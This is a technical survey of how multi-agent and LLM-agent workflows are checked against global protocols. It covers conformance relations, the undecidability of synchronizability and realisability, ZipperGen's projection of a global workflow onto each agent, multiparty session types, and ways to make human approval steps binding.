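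This is also how the bisimulation relation detects that the wrong participant is making a choice. Silent steps carry no names, so the relation can't identify the decider directly, but it can distinguish a booking system that follows the customer's decision from one that commits in advance, because they leave different messages possible. The result also depends on how the choreography is drawn. If the diagram had an event-based gateway after the reply instead of an exclusive one, case 5 would fail as well, because the customer's silent decision rules out one of the two messages and that version of the choreography has no state after the reply where only one of them remains possible.

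Corradini and colleagues take it as a sign that a system may be repairable if it passes only the trace relation. For case 6 they propose an adapter, a small program placed in front of the booking system. It waits for the customer's message and then steers the booking system onto the right branch, so the company can leave its process unchanged. They expect repairs to be harder when even the trace relation fails, but concede that this is only a rule of thumb. A system can satisfy the trace relation even when no adapter can be built for it, and some failures of the trace relation are easy to fix.

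### Why reading counts and sending doesn't

The verdict on case 1 depends on the decision to make only reading visible. If sending were visible instead, the same three processes would pass both relations, because the customer always sends "book" before "pay". That decision follows the BPMN standard, in which a choreography task is complete when the receiver reads the message.

In a simple choreography, participant A sends B a message *m1* and then a message *m2*. A check that considered only sends would accept a B that reads the messages in the opposite order or never reads one of them. A check that considered both sends and reads would reject even a B that reads them correctly, because A may send *m2* before B has read *m1*. To prevent this, A would have to wait for B to acknowledge *m1*, and the acknowledgement would serve no other purpose.

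Making only reading visible has its own drawback when a system also contains hidden messages. Suppose A should send a request and B should respond. In one of the paper's examples, B can send its response before reading the request, and a hidden message ensures that A reads the response only after B has read the request. The visible order is correct, so the system conforms. Corradini and colleagues accept this if the two messages are unrelated, but say it may be undesirable if the second is supposed to answer the first. If the request were a document and the response an approval, the check would pass an approver that sent its approval before reading the document.

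### The publishing workflow under the same check

The correct publishing workflow satisfies both relations. In the version with the circular wait, Publisher waits for a text from Drafter, but Drafter has no task that sends one. The system is therefore not well-composed, and the check ends there. Comparing two lists would have revealed this fault, which both teams missed in their own tests.

If somebody skipped this test and compared the models anyway, the trace relation would fail too, because the choreography can produce "draft, cleared, published" but the faulty system can never produce "published" after "cleared". The trace relation therefore detects a deadlock if every run on that path ends in it, but misses a deadlock that only some runs reach. For example, Drafter might decide after each draft whether to wait for "revise" or for "published", as an LLM agent could if its developers gave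 it a separate waiting tool for each. The workflow would deadlock whenever Drafter guessed wrong, but the message lists and traces would still match, and only the bisimulation relation would fail.

In the version with the skipped check, Drafter can send its text directly to Publisher, and Publisher can accept it. This message needs its own name, here "direct text", because C4's composition rule allows each message name only one receiver. The system is well-composed. The choreography does not list "direct text", so hiding makes it silent and removes the violating message from the comparison. Both relations still fail, because Drafter reads "published" without an earlier "draft" or "cleared", which the choreography does not allow.

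This depends on the protocol having a listed message after the bypass. If the agreement ended with "cleared", a run that bypassed Checker would contain no visible messages. The empty sequence is the beginning of every run, so the trace relation would pass. The bisimulation relation would still fail, because the choreography always allows a "draft" at the start, but none can follow once Drafter has taken the direct route.

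The result for the livelock depends on whether Checker can approve a draft. If it can only answer "revise", both relations fail because "cleared" never becomes possible. If it can approve a draft but never does, both relations pass.

### What a pass leaves open

Hiding applies to every message outside the choreography, including messages to participants the choreography doesn't mention. A booking system that forwarded each itinerary to an advertiser would still conform. A system that exchanged hidden messages with a supplier indefinitely would also conform, as long as it could always continue with the booking, because the bisimulation relation ignores the number of silent steps.

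Neither definition includes a condition about finishing. Suppose that after the ticket, the customer waits for a "receipt" message that the choreography doesn't list and that the booking system sends only on a branch it may not take. The customer can wait forever, but both relations still hold because the choreography has no messages left to match. The bisimulation relation is therefore sensitive to deadlock only up to the last listed message.

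Tasks inside a participant are silent as well. In the publishing workflow, the most important step is Checker's reading and judging of the draft. If Checker's team deleted that task from its diagram but kept the two verdicts, the comparison would give the same result. An agreement can make such a step visible by requiring a message about it, such as a list of the faults found, but the check would then establish only that Checker sends the list.

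Corradini and colleagues leave out data to cover all possible runs, rather than only those for particular inputs. This can hide errors, as in their second example, where a bar must ask for a customer's age if the customer orders an alcoholic drink. Without data, the choreography has one branch with an age check and one without. The corresponding collaboration satisfies the trace relation, even though a customer could order alcohol and take the branch without the check. Corradini and colleagues then add conditions on the type of drink and the customer's age to the gateways, and report that the refined version satisfies the bisimulation relation. Their formal syntax cannot express such conditions, so this result relies on an argument outside the definitions.

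They correctly argue that data can only restrict what a model does, but a restriction can cause a failure. When the conditions on both branches of a gateway are false, a participant gets stuck where it would have continued in the model without data.

The models also leave out timing, which BPMN doesn't specify precisely in choreography diagrams, and error handling, which was omitted to keep the theory manageable. Both matter for agents, because developers often rely on time limits to get a workflow out of a deadlock. None of the six combinations includes a customer that gives up after an hour and sends "abort".

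### A process model for a language model

Most importantly, the check requires a process model of every participant. A company that runs a conventional booking system may already have one, but for an LLM agent, someone has to find a substitute. That substitute can hide a fault if it omits something the agent can do, such as Drafter messaging Publisher directly, or if it includes a required message that the agent never sends.

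One possible source is the code around the language model. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automatically extract a graph of steps and transitions from workflows written in four common agent frameworks. Their tool searches the graph for steps with no way forward, loops with no exit and paths that avoid a required human approval. They wrote 18 test workflows with typical mistakes, and the tool found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. These rates don't show how common such defects are in practice, but in one workflow the tool found a path without the required review that random test runs had missed.

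The graph shows only what the tool can identify in the code. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the tool recognises a human approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would misclassify a step called "legal sign-off" as a model call. The analysis also excludes the language model's output and treats every conditional branch as possible. For an agent with one model in a loop and twenty tools, the graph would show little about the order in which the agent uses them.

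Another source is the agent's past behaviour. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from the recorded runs of LLM agents. Each machine has a starting state and one state for each type of action, with a transition wherever one action directly followed another. On twelve public datasets, this produced machines of 7 to 43 states, each within a second. One machine, built from four language models' runs on the same customer-service tasks, could replay the runs of all four. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of actions more than the model does. But the perfect replay is not very surprising, because the machine was built from all four models' runs. It is more informative that machines built separately for each model shared 80–92% of their transitions.

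Such a machine would be a risky substitute in a conformance check. It contains only what the agent has already done, and the method discards a transition that occurred only once if the records contain an alternative. If Drafter had bypassed Checker in one run out of 200, the bypass would be missing from the model. By the paper's formula, for a coding agent with 51 transitions, it takes about 700 runs to be 95% sure of observing every transition that occurs in at least 1% of runs, and twice as many for transitions that occur in one run out of 200. Every state also counts as an acceptable place to stop, so the machine can't distinguish an agent that has finished from one that is waiting. When the researchers altered real sequences by one step, the machines were worst at rejecting those with a step deleted, which is the error a check for skipped steps needs to catch.

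Querying the agent directly is not much easier. Some algorithms learn a state machine by giving a system carefully chosen inputs, but *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it operates real software. Its method uses two to ten recorded runs to identify the states that every successful run must visit. This could help specify the required steps, but ten runs are far too few to reveal a rare shortcut.

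The remaining option is to write the model first and make the agent follow it. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes LLM agents working within a BPMN diagram that defines the activities, paths and participants. The diagram can serve as the process model for the check if the software running the agent blocks every message the diagram doesn't allow. *Concordat* (2026) enforces a protocol in a similar way, by changing what the language model can choose from on each turn. With this enforcement, Drafter could still write a poor text, but it could no longer send it directly to Publisher.

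## A decidability claim that proved false, and what a checker can promise

The travel-booking example showed that the agreement itself can contain a fault that only an extra message can repair. A realisability check can find such a fault before any company proposes a process. A program can perform this check for every protocol only if realisability is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer. Whether it is decidable depends on how messages travel and what kinds of choice the protocol allows. Several published papers were wrong about whether a closely related problem is decidable.

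### Two protocols that nobody can follow

Suppose agent A tells B to archive a file, and then C tells D to delete the original. C takes no part in the first exchange, so it gets no signal telling it when to start. If its team builds it to start immediately, D may delete the file before B has archived it. To fix the protocol, B can send C an "archived" message, and C can wait for that message before it contacts D.

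*Choreographies and Behavioural Contracts on the Way to Dynamic Updates* (2014) gives the general condition, called connectedness for sequence. When one part of a protocol follows another, every exchange that can end the first part must share a participant with every exchange that can begin the second. The archive protocol fails this condition because the exchange between A and B shares no participant with the one between C and D. The condition would also hold if A sent C the extra message. But over a network, C could then receive A's message and have the file deleted before A's instruction reached B.

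In the other protocol, a shop owes a customer compensation, and either A tells the bank B to pay a refund or C tells the warehouse D to send a voucher. If A and C both act, the customer gets both, and if each leaves it to the other, the customer gets nothing. This is a non-local choice, meaning that several participants can each make it without knowing what the others have decided. One repair is to have A decide and send C a message, either "mine" or "yours".

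The 2014 paper's corresponding condition, unique point of choice, requires the first exchanges of any two branches to share a participant. Both branches must also involve the same participants, so that no participant waits for a message from the branch not taken. Strictly, B and D would therefore need messages too, unless they are standing services like Checker, which are allowed to stop while waiting.

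*Amending Choreographies* (2013) describes a procedure that always finishes and turns any choreography into one that meets these conditions. However, *Now It Compiles! Certified Automatic Repair of Uncompilable Protocols* (2023) points out that the added messages create dependencies that can rule out runs the original allowed. In its example, P sends Q a message, and R decides whether to send one to P. In the original, R can decide against it and stop before P and Q have communicated. After the repair, R must tell P its decision either way, and P can receive it only after communicating with Q, so R can no longer stop before then.

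Under some theories, the archive protocol is not faulty. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* considers only the order of events at each participant and the fact that each message is sent before it is received. "A to B, then C to D" therefore means the same as "C to D, then A to B", and a protocol of this form is realisable. A tool based on that reading would accept the archive protocol, and D could still delete the file too early. The order is guaranteed only if the protocol includes a message that enforces it.

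### How the channel changes the answer

How messages travel has hardly mattered so far. In synchronous communication, or direct handover, sending and receiving are a single step that happens only when both sides are ready. With peer-to-peer queues, as in Li's model, each sender has a separate FIFO channel to each receiver. With mailboxes, all messages to one receiver wait in a single queue.

Li and Stutz (2026), in *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony*, give a protocol in which P picks one of two values and all three participants must exchange that value. R doesn't see P's choice. This is harmless with direct handover, because either side of an exchange can refuse it, so only the matching value gets through. With queues, a receiver can't refuse, so R can send the wrong value, which violates the protocol as soon as R sends it.

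A two-party example in *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* fails in a different way. Each party may send a message and must then wait for an acknowledgement. With direct handover, only one of them can send at a time, but with queues, both can send at the same time. Each then waits for an acknowledgement that the other can no longer send.

Giving each participant one mailbox for all senders, instead of a separate queue for each, can help or hurt a protocol. Suppose Q must read a message from P and then one from R. This works with separate queues, but in a mailbox R's message may arrive first and block the one Q is waiting for. In another protocol from the same paper, R receives one message from P and one from Q, and can tell from their order which of two branches the others took. A mailbox preserves that order, which separate queues would lose.

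Both of these protocols are realisable with direct handover, which illustrates a general theorem in the paper. If a protocol is realisable under any communication model that includes direct handover as a special case, it is also realisable under direct handover. A protocol that fails under direct handover therefore fails under those other models too, but one that passes may still fail under them. For a pass to carry over to peer-to-peer queues, three more conditions must hold. It must be possible to reorder every run, without changing what any participant does, so that each message is either read immediately or never read. No message may remain unread at the end, and the system must not deadlock. The theorem doesn't cover mailboxes or queues of limited size.

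### The shortcut that failed

Direct handover is much easier to check because there are no channels, so the possible configurations are just the finitely many combinations of the participants' states. With unlimited queues, any non-trivial property of a system's overall behaviour is undecidable, an old result that Stutz and D'Osualdo (2025) recall in *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols*. Knowing that the queues make no difference in a given system would therefore help a great deal.

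Samik Basu and Tevfik Bultan introduced synchronizability for this in 2011. A system is synchronizable if it can produce exactly the same sequences of sends with queues as with direct handover. (A stricter version also compares the configurations it reaches with all queues empty.) Suppose one machine sends *a* and *b* to another, which reads them in that order. This system is synchronizable, because a queue only delays the reading. If the sender also sends a *c* that its partner never reads, the system is not synchronizable, because *c* can enter a queue but can't be handed over directly.

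Synchronizability, unlike realisability, is a property of given machines, so checking it requires a model of every agent. Basu, Bultan and a co-author claimed in several papers that a small test, which always finishes, was enough. The test gives every queue room for one message, and they claimed that if no new sequence of sends appears, none will appear with larger queues.

Finkel and Lozes (2017), in *Synchronizability of Communicating Finite State Machines Is Not Decidable*, refuted the claim with three small machines. With names added, they work as follows:

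- Author sends Reviewer two files and then sends Editor "sent".
- Editor reads "sent" and sends Reviewer "deadline".
- Reviewer either reads two files and then "deadline", or reads "deadline" first and sends Author "nothing received".

| Room in each queue | What happens | Longest sequence of sends |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct handover) | Reviewer must take both files before Author can go on | file, file, sent, deadline |
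| One message | Reviewer must take the first file before Author can send the second, and has then chosen its branch | file, file, sent, deadline |
| Two messages | Both files can wait in the queue while "deadline" reaches Reviewer through Editor | file, file, sent, deadline, nothing received |

The one-message test passes, but with slightly larger queues Reviewer can report files as missing when they are already in its own queue. No fixed test size solves the problem. If Author sends three files, the fault appears only when the queue has room for three, and the same pattern holds for any number of files.

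This example doesn't work with mailboxes, because the files would be ahead of "deadline" in Reviewer's single queue. Finkel and Lozes therefore built a different system for mailboxes, and it also passes with room for one message and fails with room for two. Together, the two counterexamples contradict theorems in four papers and a lemma that a fifth relies on.

### Why no better test exists

Finkel and Lozes proved that the problem is undecidable for peer-to-peer queues. The failed shortcut alone didn't prove this, since a cleverer test might still have worked. The proof uses a queue as unlimited memory, which lets a finite machine carry out any computation by writing symbols to the queue and reading them back. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever read a particular symbol *m*.

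Finkel and Lozes turn any such program into a system of three machines. Machine 1 runs the program, and its channel to machine 2 serves as the memory. Machine 1 writes a symbol by sending it to machine 2. To read one back, machine 1 sends machine 2 an order through machine 3. Machine 2 then takes the symbol from the channel and confirms through machine 3.

With direct handover the channel can't store anything, so this system would otherwise behave differently with queues. To hide that difference, machine 2 gets a second mode, in which it accepts every symbol immediately and confirms every order without checking the memory, except that it stops at an order to read *m*. Using this mode, the system can produce by direct handover every sequence of sends that the real simulation can produce with queues, except those in which machine 2 confirms reading *m*. Queues therefore add a new sequence exactly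 when the program ever reads *m*. A reliable test for synchronizability would determine whether the program does so, which no algorithm can do.

The problem is decidable on a ring, where each machine sends only to the next. A system of two machines counts as a ring. On a ring, the one-message test is correct, and a system that passes it never leaves a message permanently unread. Each machine has only one incoming queue, so a message can't overtake another by a different route, as "deadline" did.

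Finkel and Lozes left open whether synchronisability is decidable for mailboxes, though some later papers cite them as having settled it. In *Synchronisability in Mailbox Communication*, Di Giusto, Laversa and Peters (2024) proved that it is undecidable if the model distinguishes states where a machine may stop from states where it may not, as most workflow models do. The question remained open for models where every state counts as a possible end, though they found it decidable when the connections form a tree. It is also decidable if the channels keep no order at all, although the one-message test fails there too.

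### What remains decidable, and at what cost

The difficulty remains when one starts from a protocol instead of finished agents. Realisability with peer-to-peer queues has been known to be undecidable in general since 2003, and Li and Stutz have now proved the same for direct handover. They adapt a construction that turns any program into a protocol that is realisable exactly when the program never accepts its input. The proof needs five participants. The problem is decidable for three or fewer, and the answer for four is only partly known.

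Restricting the protocol makes checking easier. The table gives the best complexity bounds in Li and Stutz and in *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability*. A PSPACE problem needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the protocol, although the time may grow exponentially. EXPTIME and EXPSPACE allow exponential time and exponential memory, respectively. For a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short justification that a program can verify quickly.

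| Restriction on the protocol | Direct handover | Peer-to-peer queues |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| One sender decides at each branch | PSPACE | co-NP-complete |
| Any two options at a branch share a participant | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| At most three participants | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Each behaviour appears only once in the protocol, up to the order of unrelated exchanges | EXPTIME | – |

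These are worst cases, and a protocol with a dozen exchanges is unlikely to come near them. The EXPSPACE results rely on a complement, a second protocol that describes exactly the behaviour the original forbids. Not every protocol has a complement, but one is easy to construct for protocols in these two classes.

Schewe, Aït-Ameur and Benyagoub (2020), in *Realisability of Control-State Choreographies*, describe another decidable case, in which every participant's machine is a projection of the choreography. In this case, a condition on sequences and a condition on choices are each necessary and together sufficient. They claim decidability only for purely sequential choreographies, which prescribe one exchange after another. This doesn't contradict Li and Stutz, because the claim doesn't cover protocols that leave the order of unrelated exchanges open.

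The restriction to one sender per branch, called sender-driven choice, is probably the most useful in practice. Stutz and D'Osualdo define a large class of "tame" protocols around it and give a PSPACE method that finds local machines for such a protocol whenever any exist. Generating the agents' parts this way avoids checking finished agents against each other, but the protocol still has to be realisable. In their example, an arbiter tells either P or Q that it has won an election, and the winner informs the loser. This works, but the protocol fails if the loser must inform the winner instead, because the loser has received no message showing that it lost.

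A complete method is valuable because it rejects only protocols that are faulty. According to Stutz and D'Osualdo, existing frameworks based on multiparty session types, a widely studied way to describe protocols, also reject the version that works, because they require every branch to have the same receiver as well as the same sender. They would reject the publishing protocol for the same reason, since Checker sends "revise" to Drafter but "cleared" to Publisher. A developer might then waste time looking for a fault that isn't there.

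Even sender-driven choice excludes some reasonable protocols. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* gives a simplified version of MQTT, a protocol for distributing messages to subscribers, in which either of two clients may publish first. This version is realisable even though that branch has no single sender. But Stutz and D'Osualdo show that if the restriction is dropped altogether, it is undecidable whether a projection exists.

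### Bound the queues, restrict the protocol or accept "unknown"

A checker for peer-to-peer queues can't handle every system while always finishing and always being right. It can restrict itself to protocols from a decidable class, with the losses just described, or it can limit the size of the queues, as many practical model checkers do, which makes the search finite. A failure found with limited queues is real if the actual queues are at least that large. A pass covers only queues up to the limit, as the Reviewer example shows.

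However, if a search gives every queue room for three messages and no queue ever holds three, the result is complete, because larger queues would change nothing. This happens in the Reviewer example, where Author sends only two files. In the publishing protocol, at most one message is in transit at a time, so room for two is enough. Undecidability is therefore no obstacle for many real workflows. The difficult cases are loops in which someone can keep sending without waiting for an answer.

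For those, a checker can try larger and larger queues. The search will eventually find a counterexample if the system isn't synchronizable, but it may never end if the system is, so at some point the checker has to stop and report "unknown". The checker can also test whether the system belongs to a class that is easier to analyse. For one restricted form of mailbox communication, *An automata-based approach for synchronizable mailbox communication* (2024) shows that this test is PSPACE-complete.

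### Which model fits agents on the web

An ordinary web request, in which the caller waits for a response, is comparable to direct handover if the receiving agent deals with the message before its server responds. But an LLM agent may take minutes, so the server may well confirm receipt immediately and leave the message for the agent to read later. The response then shows only that the message has reached a queue. Assuming direct handover in that case could hide the kind of fault that Finkel and Lozes found.

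WebSocket, a standard for keeping a two-way connection open, lets either side send at any moment, so messages can cross on the way. Two parties can then deadlock in practice, each waiting for the other's acknowledgement. The protocol needs a rule for crossing messages, for example that one named side always gives way.

Peer-to-peer queues are a reasonable model if each pair of agents keeps one connection open, or if the agents number their messages and read them in order. Separate web requests from the same sender can arrive out of order, so unordered channels are a safer model for them. An agent that works through a single list of incoming tasks has a mailbox, and the theory is less helpful for mailboxes. If the software puts all waiting messages into the language model's prompt at once, the language model can respond to any of them, so a FIFO queue describes this case poorly.

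Nearly all these results also assume that every message arrives exactly once. On the web, a connection can fail after the receiver has accepted a message but before the sender learns of it, and the sender may then send it again. Developers have to either detect duplicates and resend lost messages, or include duplication and loss in the model.

Requiring an acknowledgement after every message is an easy precaution that keeps the queues short and a complete search possible, but it doesn't make a protocol realisable. Li and Stutz note that their protocol with the two values works only with direct handover, even though the receiver acknowledges every message immediately. R still needs a message containing P's choice.

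## Generating each agent's part from one global workflow

A developer can avoid many of these faults by generating the agents' parts from the protocol, instead of building the agents first and then checking them. Bollig and colleagues built ZipperGen, a Python tool that does this for LLM agents. The developer writes one workflow for the whole group. ZipperGen derives a program for each participant and adds the messages that participants need to follow one another's decisions. It needs no realisability check, because the derivation works for every valid workflow in its language.

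### A critique that arrives too late

A simplified version of their review workflow has four participants:

```
if needs_review @ Planner then
    Planner sends the plan to Reviewer
    Reviewer writes a critique
    Reviewer sends the critique to Orchestrator
else
    Planner records that it skipped the review
Planner sends the plan to Executor
Executor carries out the plan
Executor sends the result to Orchestrator
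```

The note "@ Planner" means Planner makes the decision. Orchestrator has to collect the result and any critique, but it can't see what Planner decided. If Orchestrator's team builds it to always wait for a critique, it waits forever whenever Planner skips the review.

Polling seems to solve this. Orchestrator keeps checking its channels and acts on whatever it finds, so a critique means that there was a review, and a result without a critique means that there wasn't. But Planner doesn't wait for Reviewer before it sends the plan to Executor, so the following can happen:

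| Event | Orchestrator | Unread messages |
|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses a review and sends the plan to Reviewer and Executor | polls | both copies of the plan |
| Executor carries out the plan and sends the result | polls | Reviewer's copy, result |
| Orchestrator reads the result | assumes there was no review and stops | Reviewer's copy |
| Reviewer reads the plan and sends a critique | has stopped | critique |

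After the last event, no participant can take another step and the critique is still in its channel, so the run is stuck by Li's definition. This would never show up in tests with a fast reviewer, and a longer timeout on Orchestrator's wait for the critique would make it rarer but not prevent it.

In ZipperGen's version, Planner sends Orchestrator a control message containing its decision. After a "yes", Orchestrator waits for the critique before reading the result, which can stay in its own channel until then. After a "no", Orchestrator waits only for the result.

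### One owner for every choice

ZipperGen's language has only a few constructs. The projection of workflow *P* onto participant *A*, written π_A(*P*), is the program that *A* runs.

| Construct | Meaning | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| msg *A*(*x*) → *B*(*y*) | *A* sends values *x*, and *B* stores them as *y* | a send for *A*, a receive for *B*, nothing for others |
| act *A*: *y* = *f*(*x*) | *A* performs an action, such as calling a language model or asking a person | the action for *A*, nothing for others |
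| *P*; *Q* | *P*, then *Q* | π_A(*P*); π_A(*Q*) for every *A* |
| if *c*@*B* then *P* else *Q* | *B* chooses a branch | the rule below |
| while *c*@*B* do *P* exit *Q* | *B* decides before each round whether to continue | a similar rule |

ZipperGen knows what type of value an action returns, but otherwise treats actions as opaque.

Every choice and loop has exactly one owner, which rules out the non-local choices of the previous section. For a choice owned by *B*, let *R* be the set of all other participants that appear in *P* or *Q*. The projection is then as follows:

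- *B* evaluates *c*. If *c* is true, *B* sends "true" to every member of *R* and continues with π_B(*P*). If *c* is false, *B* sends "false" to every member of *R* and continues with π_B(*Q*).
- Each *A* in *R* waits for *B*'s control message. On "true" it continues with π_A(*P*), and on "false" with π_A(*Q*).
- Everyone else does nothing.

In a loop, the owner sends "true" before each round and "false" when it leaves. Each control message carries a tag for its choice or loop, and ordinary messages can't contain such tags, so no participant can mistake an ordinary message for a control message.

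The coin-toss example shows what these messages do in a loop. Without them, agent A's program would be a series of tosses ending in tails, and agent B's would be any number of steps, so a run could have three heads and five steps. With them, if A tosses three heads, it sends three "true" messages and one "false", and B takes three steps. A can finish all its tosses before B takes its first step, because the control messages stay in the channel until B reads them.

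ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* contains a short example with control messages that a programmer could easily forget. Writer drafts a tweet and sends it to Editor. If Editor approves, it sends the tweet to User. Otherwise it returns the tweet to Writer, who revises it and sends it to User. The projection makes Editor announce its decision to both of the others. Without these messages, Writer wouldn't know whether to expect the tweet back, and User wouldn't know whose message to wait for. (The revised tweet also reaches User without a second look from Editor. That may be intended, but if it's an oversight, the projection reproduces it exactly.)

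The generated programs stay small. In a workflow with *n* participants and |*P*| constructs, each construct adds at most one piece of code per participant, and each choice or loop adds at most 2(*n* − 1) instructions to send control messages. The programs therefore have at most *n*|*P*| + 2(*n* − 1)|*P*| pieces in total, so the size of each projection is O(*n*|*P*|). For five participants and 40 constructs, the limit is 520 pieces.

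### What the proof guarantees

Bollig and colleagues describe a run by listing each participant's events in order. A run is complete if every participant has finished and has read every message sent to it. Their correctness theorem applies to every well-typed workflow, which roughly means that the types match and each participant uses only values it has. It has two parts:

- For every run of the workflow, the generated programs have a complete run that is identical once the control messages are removed.
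- Every complete run of the generated programs is a run of the workflow once the control messages are removed.

Removing control messages serves the same purpose as hiding "ack" in the travel-booking example.

Let ⟦*D*⟧ be the set of complete runs of the generated programs *D*, and ⟦*D*⟧pref the set of their partial runs. *D* is deadlock-free if for every *M* in ⟦*D*⟧pref there is an *M′* in ⟦*D*⟧ such that *M* ⪯ *M′*, meaning that each participant's events in *M* are the beginning of its events in *M′*. This means that however far the participants have come, they can all still finish. The programs generated from any well-typed workflow are deadlock-free.

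For other programs, this definition could hide a deadlock, as the trace relation did with the guessing booking system. ZipperGen's programs avoid this problem by recording each decision as an event, so a partial run shows which branches the participants have taken.

The difficult part of the proof is the sequence *P*; *Q*, because participants move from *P* to *Q* at different times. In the review workflow, Executor may be done while Reviewer is still reading. The central lemma shows that participants still in *P* can always complete it consistently with what the others have already done in *Q*. Bollig and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof covers the mathematical model, not the Python code. ZipperGen also offers parallel branches, which the published theorem does not cover.

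The theorem covers only runs that end, so a Checker that could approve a draft but never does would still cause a livelock. In another of the paper's examples, two language models assess whether a diagnosis such as sepsis fits a patient's notes, and exchange reasons until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they never agree, the answer is "unknown". One model controls the loop and tells the other when it ends, so the other isn't left waiting as Publisher was when Drafter reached its private limit of five rounds. But the developer has to make sure that an action increases a counter in each round, or the loop may never end.

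### Keeping an approval ahead of the action

In the review workflow, Executor can carry out the plan before Reviewer has read it. The projection is correct, because "*P*; *Q*" orders only each participant's own events, and steps by different participants can happen in either order unless messages connect them. ZipperGen would therefore accept the archive protocol from the previous section, in which D may delete the original before B has archived it.

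To make an approval binding, the developer can put the action inside a choice that depends on the approval:

```
Planner sends the plan to Approver
Approver asks a person and stores the answer as approved
if approved @ Approver then
    Approver sends the plan to Executor
    Executor carries out the plan
else
    nothing
```

Executor appears in one of the branches, so its program begins by waiting for Approver's control message. Approver sends that message only after evaluating the condition, which it can do only after the person has answered. This order holds however slow the network is, so Executor could not go ahead before the person answered, even if it already had the plan.

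A mandatory approval also should not depend on a choice made by the agent it is meant to control. In the review workflow, Planner decides whether there is a review at all. If the review is meant to catch Planner's mistakes, skipping it could be one of those mistakes.

People may take hours to answer, so ZipperGen saves messages, decisions and answers in a database. If the program restarts, it replays what has already happened and doesn't ask for the same approval again.

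### Workflows written by a planning model

When the steps aren't known in advance, ZipperGen can have a language model write a workflow while the system runs. The model receives the task, the input values, the rules of the language, and a list of workers and actions. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax, types and data flow, then projects and runs it. By default, the model may only arrange existing actions in a sequence, but the developer can also permit choices, loops and new actions. The new workflow can't access the participants or variables of the outer one, though its actions may still affect the outside world.

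The guarantee against deadlock holds no matter who wrote the workflow, but the workflow can still be wrong. In a small test, Bollig and colleagues asked six models to divide the calculation of (2 − 4) · (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − *x*) among three calculators, with *x* equal to 2 or 3. When *x* is 3, the formula divides by zero, and the instruction was to return 0 for the whole expression. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts.

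| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The other three models, GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models, never wrote a valid workflow. Every valid workflow ran to the end, but some returned −10 instead of 0 because they applied the zero rule only to the division.

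These models are old and the sample is tiny, so the error rates don't carry over to current models. But no syntax or type check could have caught this error, because both versions are valid workflows. Errors in ordering may be more serious. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) examined how models read the kind of diagram that ZipperGen's language is based on. The models could handle the basic concepts but struggled with composition, concurrency and interleaving. A planner with this weakness might write an approval and an action one after the other with no message between them, and ZipperGen would run that workflow too.

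### Separate programs, each checked against its own type

Multiparty session types also start from a global description, called a global type, and project it onto each participant. The resulting local type specifies which messages the participant may send and must be ready to receive, and in what order. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2026) explain in *Less is More Revisited* that each participant's program only has to be checked against its own local type. If all the programs pass, the system is free of deadlocks. More than 25 programming languages and tools support this approach.

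This approach suits separate teams better than ZipperGen does, because a team can write its agent in its own language and check it without seeing anyone else's code. The check is also easier, because with unlimited queues, no algorithm can decide in general whether separately written local types fit together, but checking a program against a type projected from a global one is decidable.

The disadvantage is that projection can fail. In an example from Hou and colleagues, A sends B either "greet" or "farewell", and C must then send A the other one. C receives no message from either agent, so it can't know which to send. Projection works out C's part in each branch and tries to merge the two parts. The merge succeeds if the parts are the same, or if C can tell the branches apart by receiving different messages from the same sender. It fails if C has to send different messages or receive messages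 from different senders.

ZipperGen would accept this protocol and add a control message from A to C. The tweet workflow is similar. User must receive a message from either Editor or Writer, so a standard projection fails until somebody adds the messages from Editor that ZipperGen generates.

The designer has to spend some time on a rejected protocol, but the rejection shows where information is missing, and the repaired protocol lists every message that the parties have to implement. ZipperGen's rule also leads to unnecessary messages, because it requires informing everyone who appears in either branch of the decision, even a participant whose part is the same in both. Two companies might not want to tell a third about every decision.

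Some proofs about session types have also been incorrect. Several papers that allowed C to receive different messages in different branches assumed that the local types of any two participants would mirror each other. About ten years after session types for several parties appeared, Scalas and Yoshida discovered that this assumption can fail, and some later papers treated the approach as unsound. Hou and colleagues prove that the original papers' conclusion was right, replacing the faulty assumption with a weaker one, that each participant's type is a safe substitute for its projection. Their proof covers direct handover but not queues.

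Bergenti and colleagues use session types to generate agent skeletons, to which a developer can add the decision logic. In their example, a broker receives a request and may ask a group of helpers to carry it out. If the broker refuses, it must also send "stop" to the helpers, which played no part in the refusal but would otherwise keep waiting. Ordinary session types fix the participants at the start. Bergenti and colleagues add groups of any size, whose members communicate with one coordinator and can leave during the run. Workflows that recruit agents as they run would need a similar extension.

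### Replacing one part safely

Teams also change their agents after the system is running. A new version is a safe substitute if the other agents can continue unchanged without getting stuck. It may accept more kinds of message than the old one and choose among fewer kinds to send. If messages are queued, it may also move a receive ahead of receives from other participants, and a send ahead of receives or of sends to other participants.

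*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, in which a language model writes such variants. The paper's main example is a system that trains a shared model on several clients' data. An aggregator reads an update from client *p*, then one from client *q*, and sends the model store either a standard or a weighted result. It can be safely replaced by an aggregator that reads *q*'s update first or by one that always sends the standard result. An aggregator that stops reading *q*'s updates is unsafe and can lead to deadlock.

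Syntropy checks the model's output at two points. After each token, a quick test discards any partial output that can't become a valid variant. When the variant is finished, a slower test compares it with the original type. No algorithm can decide every such comparison, so this test is conservative and rejects some valid variants.

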